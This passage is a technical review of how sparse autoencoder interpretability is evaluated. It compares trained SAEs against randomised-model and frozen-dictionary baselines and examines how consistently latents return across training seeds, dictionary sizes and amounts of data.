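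This combination is better evidence of learning than either measure alone, although the experiment doesn't show that the model uses those latents. Nor does it rule out that single-token latents in a trained model are real features, since the model presumably needs to represent the current word. But if an SAE can get full marks on a test by finding only such latents, the test can't show that it has found anything more.

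In a reply quoted in the forum thread, one person attributes the result to the evaluation methods and predicts that SAE latents from random networks would look much worse on close inspection. The entropy results support this. Another participant says that no SAE trained on a random transformer would find a latent that tracks a token's position. That example is less convincing because random weights can preserve a token's position, as the high queen score for the untrained chess model suggests.

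One measure in the chess experiments clearly passes this control, since SAEs detected check perfectly in the trained model and not at all in the untrained one. No single token in the list of moves shows whether a player is in check, so latents that each respond to one token cannot detect it. Tests of this kind need labels for a property that depends on several tokens. Such labels are easy to produce for chess and harder to produce for most properties of ordinary text.

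### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also contains the experiment with 3,200 planted features, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the constant terms learn.
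- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random. Training sets each latent's direction and the threshold at which it becomes active.

They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each. The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama. These are the average scores for BatchTopK SAEs over three random seeds, with an L0 of 160:

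| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
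| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions tend to align with those in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly instead, the explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

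The automated interpretability test used GPT-4o-mini to describe 200 latents from each SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, then to judge 100 passages per latent, half of which activated it. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best latents from the restricted SAEs still seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as future events and deadlines or words for kindness.

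A random encoder can produce some readable latents because its input is still the activations of a trained model, which vary much more in some directions than in others. If they varied in only 50 dimensions, for example, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.55 with any given target direction within those dimensions. A random latent close to a concept's direction would be active mainly on texts that contain the concept. Such latents also help explain the probing scores, because the probe selects the best latents from the whole dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues likewise point out that in a dictionary this large, some latents will match a concept by chance.

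### How close the match is

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Their summary compares the two on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline produced all three of these close results. The RAVEL figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing figure from the fully frozen decoder. The soft-frozen SAE scored only 0.66 on one-latent probing.

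Their significance tests also show more differences than the word "match" suggests. They compared a fully trained SAE with a restricted one 30 times, across both SAE types, all three model layers and both ways of drawing random vectors. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the non-significant comparisons are not evidence that the SAEs are equal.

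The choice of control also depends on which part of the SAE a test uses. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder is a poor control for them because its encoder can still learn. It matched the trained SAE on some probing scores (for example, 0.70 for BatchTopK with an L0 of 225), but this shows only that latents with random decoder directions can be good detectors. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored lower than the trained SAE on both tests. Its probing score with five latents was 0.118 below the trained SAE's on layer 12 of Gemma, almost the same as the 0.114 gap between the random and trained SAEs in Chanin's audit.

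Reconstruction and RAVEL depend on the latents' directions, so the frozen decoder is the natural control for both. On layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen decoder had an explained variance of about 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Its RAVEL score was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the run and L0, while the trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

The RAVEL gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is larger than it looks, because an edit that did nothing would already score about 0.5. At an L0 of 160, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder scored 0.05 above it, about a quarter as much.

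RAVEL is not very informative at the other two locations, where even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. On Llama, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Baselines can score about as well as trained SAEs there because the test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one.

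Random directions still explained much more variance than one might expect. In the earlier calculation for random dictionaries, 160 of 73,728 directions, chosen one after another, could capture about 73% of the squared length of a vector in 2,304 dimensions. An explained variance of 0.57 is therefore possible without any learned directions.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The closest results mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder. Whether they are evidence against the tests depends on how much the decoder can learn while each direction keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its initial value.

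Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn very little. They calculate that the probability of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But this calculation concerns an exact match, and a direction can come part of the way. If r is a latent's random start, the rule allows the direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction of length one perpendicular to r. Training can choose v freely. For a typical feature direction f, the closest start has a cosine of about 0.09 with f. Turning that start towards f as far as the rule allows gives a cosine of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67. Even a start perpendicular to f could reach 0.6.

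A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about a model's directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on layer 12 of Gemma. The second column below applies the same calculation to each limit, and the first row uses the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions:

| Lowest allowed cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a typical feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
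|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting the decoder directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) closed three-quarters of the RAVEL gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. This improvement must come from what the SAE learned when its directions could move. The soft-frozen decoder's directions are therefore partly learned, and its high RAVEL score doesn't show that random directions edit facts as well as learned ones.

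The result does support the narrower criticism that a full RAVEL score cannot show that any latent points exactly along a feature, if a cosine of 0.67 with the feature is enough to get that score. Similarly, in the first-letter experiment, Gemma used the "short" latent for spelling even though its direction only slightly resembled the S direction. RAVEL also trains a mask that can combine many latents, so their random parts may partly cancel while the learned parts add up.

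Korznikov and colleagues had a second reason for trying the soft-frozen decoder. After 5% of training, most directions in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starting points, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They hypothesize that SAEs undergo "lazy training", reducing their loss mainly through small adjustments and seldom discovering new directions. But they measured the directions only over the first tenth of training, so the results don't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

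### Which scores survive

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE should train all three restricted versions on the same data, preferably with several seeds, and report the gap for each measure separately. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite both kinds of control and note that randomising the model tests for a different source of apparent interpretability than randomising components of the SAE.

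The two controls give different verdicts on the same measures:

| Measure | Random model | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Fails, with similar values for trained and random models | Passes, with a large gap for both the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder |
| Average automated interpretability | Fails | Passes against the frozen encoder but not the soft-frozen decoder |
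| Entropy together with interpretability | Passes in Pythia-6.9B | Not tested |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Not tested | Passes narrowly and not in every comparison |
| Sparse probing, five latents | Not tested | Passes more clearly |
| RAVEL | Not applicable, since a random model knows no facts to edit | Passes against the frozen decoder on layer 12 of Gemma, but is close to its floor at the other two locations |
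| Detecting check in chess | Passes | Not tested |

Explained variance shows why a measure needs both controls. It distinguishes learned dictionaries from random ones, so training an SAE clearly has an effect. But much of the structure the SAE learns to reconstruct may also exist in a transformer with random weights.

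## Retraining to see which features return

Testing repeatability takes only a second training run, whereas most of the tests so far need an outside standard, such as planted features, labels or the model's own behaviour. A researcher trains the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the seed that sets the random starting weights, and checks whether the same latents return.

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the true features. How far this holds depends on how many features the model has. Suppose it has exactly as many features as the SAE has latents, and each run gets a fraction r of its latents right. The two runs must then have at least 2r − 1 of their latents in common, so if they share only 30%, r is at most 65%. But if the model has ten times as many features as the SAE has latents, two runs could each find only true features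 and still share only about 10% of them. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one run missed some features, but the individual latents may still be correct.

Agreement between runs proves less, since principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them. SAEs can also repeat an error that lowers their loss, such as absorption in the animal example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. If their strengths also keep the same ratio, every run can learn a single direction for the pair.

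### SAEs that differ only in their seed

The latents of two SAEs come in different orders, so researchers have to match them before comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is lenient but still far closer than chance would produce. The closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 81 degrees from a given latent.

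They trained their first two SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). Some latents must therefore return in most runs and others almost never.

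Some latents that did not return were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model predicted its activity well from that description. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and was active on characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that a person would recognise.

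The share of matching latents fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary wider or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU and gated SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activation strengths agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The low figure for Llama may therefore partly reflect the wide dictionary and the length of training, as well as the larger model.

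Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the SAE loss. It could also arise if several dictionaries had the same lowest loss, and the share of matching latents is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities among those SAEs may come partly from their shared starting weights.

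### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers can also retrain with a different number of latents. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This effect is called feature splitting. Dorrell shows that the SAE objective favours such splits, so they are weak evidence of how the model organises its concepts.

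In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs of any size find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Suppose an activation contains a feature at strength 1. If the smaller SAE lacks that feature, adding a latent for it removes a squared error of 1, and they call the addition a novel latent. If the smaller SAE already represents the feature correctly, the added latent counts it twice and adds a squared error of 1. They call this a reconstruction latent.

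Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with a 768-latent SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its closest counterparts. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

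They then moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts. Both kinds of change lowered the error on average, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely and represented some too coarsely. Some novel latents may not be due to the larger size, since changing the seed can also produce latents without a close match. But SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, like these, tend to learn fairly similar latents across seeds.

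A different problem with larger SAEs is that a preference for sparsity can favour latents for combinations of features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, activates two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it activates only one.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the latent from five options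 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. By comparison, four of 2,304 random directions, chosen one after another, would capture only about 6% of the squared length of an unrelated vector. This suggests that the latents have parts in common. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

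This is weaker evidence that the model represents Einstein by combining those parts. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those of other scientists, much as neighbouring weekdays have similar directions. A meta-SAE would find shared parts in that case too. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could also include something specific to Einstein.

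Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete, that larger ones contain latents that are not atomic, and that no single size gives a canonical set. They are unsure whether such a set exists, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose call SAE features "a pragmatically useful decomposition", and Barez and colleagues recommend presenting them as one valid approximate decomposition. This view is most convincing when dictionaries differ in size. A coarse dictionary with "scientist" and "German" and a fine one with "Einstein" can both be accurate, and stitching shows how many of their latents correspond. Differences between seeds are harder to accept because nobody chose them for a purpose. A researcher who reports a latent as a discovery about the model needs further evidence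 if it appears in one run but not in the next.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. Otherwise, researchers must reinterpret the latents after every run, and any circuit they describe depends on a set of latents that may change. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is hard to reach, but they answer the pragmatic view by arguing that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.

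Their score, the pairwise MCC (PW-MCC), applies the MCC to the decoder directions of two learned dictionaries instead of those of a learned and a true one. A score of 1 means the two sets of directions are identical apart from order, sign and length.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This figure is favourable because Song and colleagues tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC across three runs. PW-MCC is an average cosine similarity between matched latents, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents were shared. The mean was 0.51 for latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

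High cosines corresponded to similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and then rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3 in a sample of 20. Pairs with a cosine below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

They also used planted features to compare agreement between runs with true recovery:

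| Planted features | Latents | MCC with the true features | PW-MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the SAEs recovered the features well but agreed less with one another. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match one feature well, and each run learns different ones. Spare latents can therefore lower agreement even when the dictionary contains nearly all the features.

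PW-MCC can be higher than true recovery. If two runs on the animal example both learn "animal" and the sum of "animal" and "dog", their PW-MCC is 1, but their MCC with the true features is 0.85, the average of 1 and 0.71. Song and colleagues suggest that PW-MCC is a practical lower bound on true recovery, because it was no higher than recovery in these experiments. However, the planted data in the table had no hierarchy like that of "animal" and "dog", so this failure could not appear in the experiments.

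### Unstable latents and reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent returns, which an average over two or three runs does not show. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of runs. They called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%.

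Repeating this for other types of SAE gave these results:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained the least variance. On Pythia, however, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more stable than ReLU SAEs. One likely reason is that their ReLU SAEs had many latents that were almost never active and matched poorly, which lowered the average agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to keep latents from becoming inactive. The stability ranking of SAE types therefore depends on how researchers train them and handle rarely active latents.

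In the main TopK experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

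Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which average automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although many still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not only on the SAE's training procedure.

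Unstable latents may still reflect something real. If several features lie in one plane, two runs may represent that plane with different sets of directions, so the individual latents change even though both runs recover the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane returned only about 25% of the time.

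In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents also concentrated in a subspace that was similar from run to run, but this subspace was large. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. If the activations have 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, that is 450 to 500 dimensions. Knowing that a latent lies in a space that large is much less informative than knowing it lies in a particular plane. The experiment with planted features shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

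### Training for stability

Nelson and colleagues designed SAEs to agree between training runs. They first allowed latents to have negative strengths, so that one latent can replace two with opposite directions. They then added a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and finally added the five-step encoder. They measured agreement between dictionaries with the same matched cosine as Song and colleagues. They also ran both SAEs on the same inputs and divided the number of matched latents active in both by the number active in either.

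| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Matched cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each SAE had 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means two TopK runs agreed on about 23 of the 40. Their dictionaries were much more alike than their active latents. A researcher who uses latents to explain a particular output therefore needs to check the active latents as well as the directions.

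Allowing negative strengths raised the agreement to about 31 of 40 but slightly increased the error. The two further changes lowered it again. Greater stability did not improve the dictionaries by other measures. The second and third SAEs in the table did no better than ordinary TopK on any of the four SAEBench tests that Nelson and colleagues ran, although Chanin considers two of those tests, SCR and TPP, unreliable.

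Gerasimov and colleagues used a more direct method, pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and using those that returned most often to initialize a new SAE of the usual size. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had competitive SAEBench scores. But this training moved some latents towards directions that returned less often, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Because the researchers chose the latents for stability, the new SAE's stability is not independent evidence that its latents are correct.

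### How far more data helps

Short training could make runs disagree simply because the SAEs have not finished learning. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and counted shared latents by the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma, the results were:

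| Activations | ReLU, shared with reference | BatchTopK, shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Many benchmark scores were already close to the reference when few latents matched. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. With the smaller amount, the RAVEL score was slightly higher (0.657 against 0.641), but the sparse probing score was lower (0.756 against 0.805). These SAEs had about 1,300 latents active on a typical token, far more than most researchers use, which makes accurate reconstruction easier.

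More latents matched under a looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder pairings give the same partner. With 5 million activations, 67% of BatchTopK latents passed this test, but only 2% also passed the cosine threshold of 0.7. Latents matched this way can still differ in meaning. In one ReLU pair with a cosine of around 0.5, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

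The reference is not a set of true features, and the table does not show how many latents two SAEs trained on 500 million activations would share. The runs also probably started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents. If the runs did share starting weights, SAEs with different seeds would probably have agreed less.

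Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, 20 times as much data as the reference SAEs received. The share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising, but increasingly slowly.
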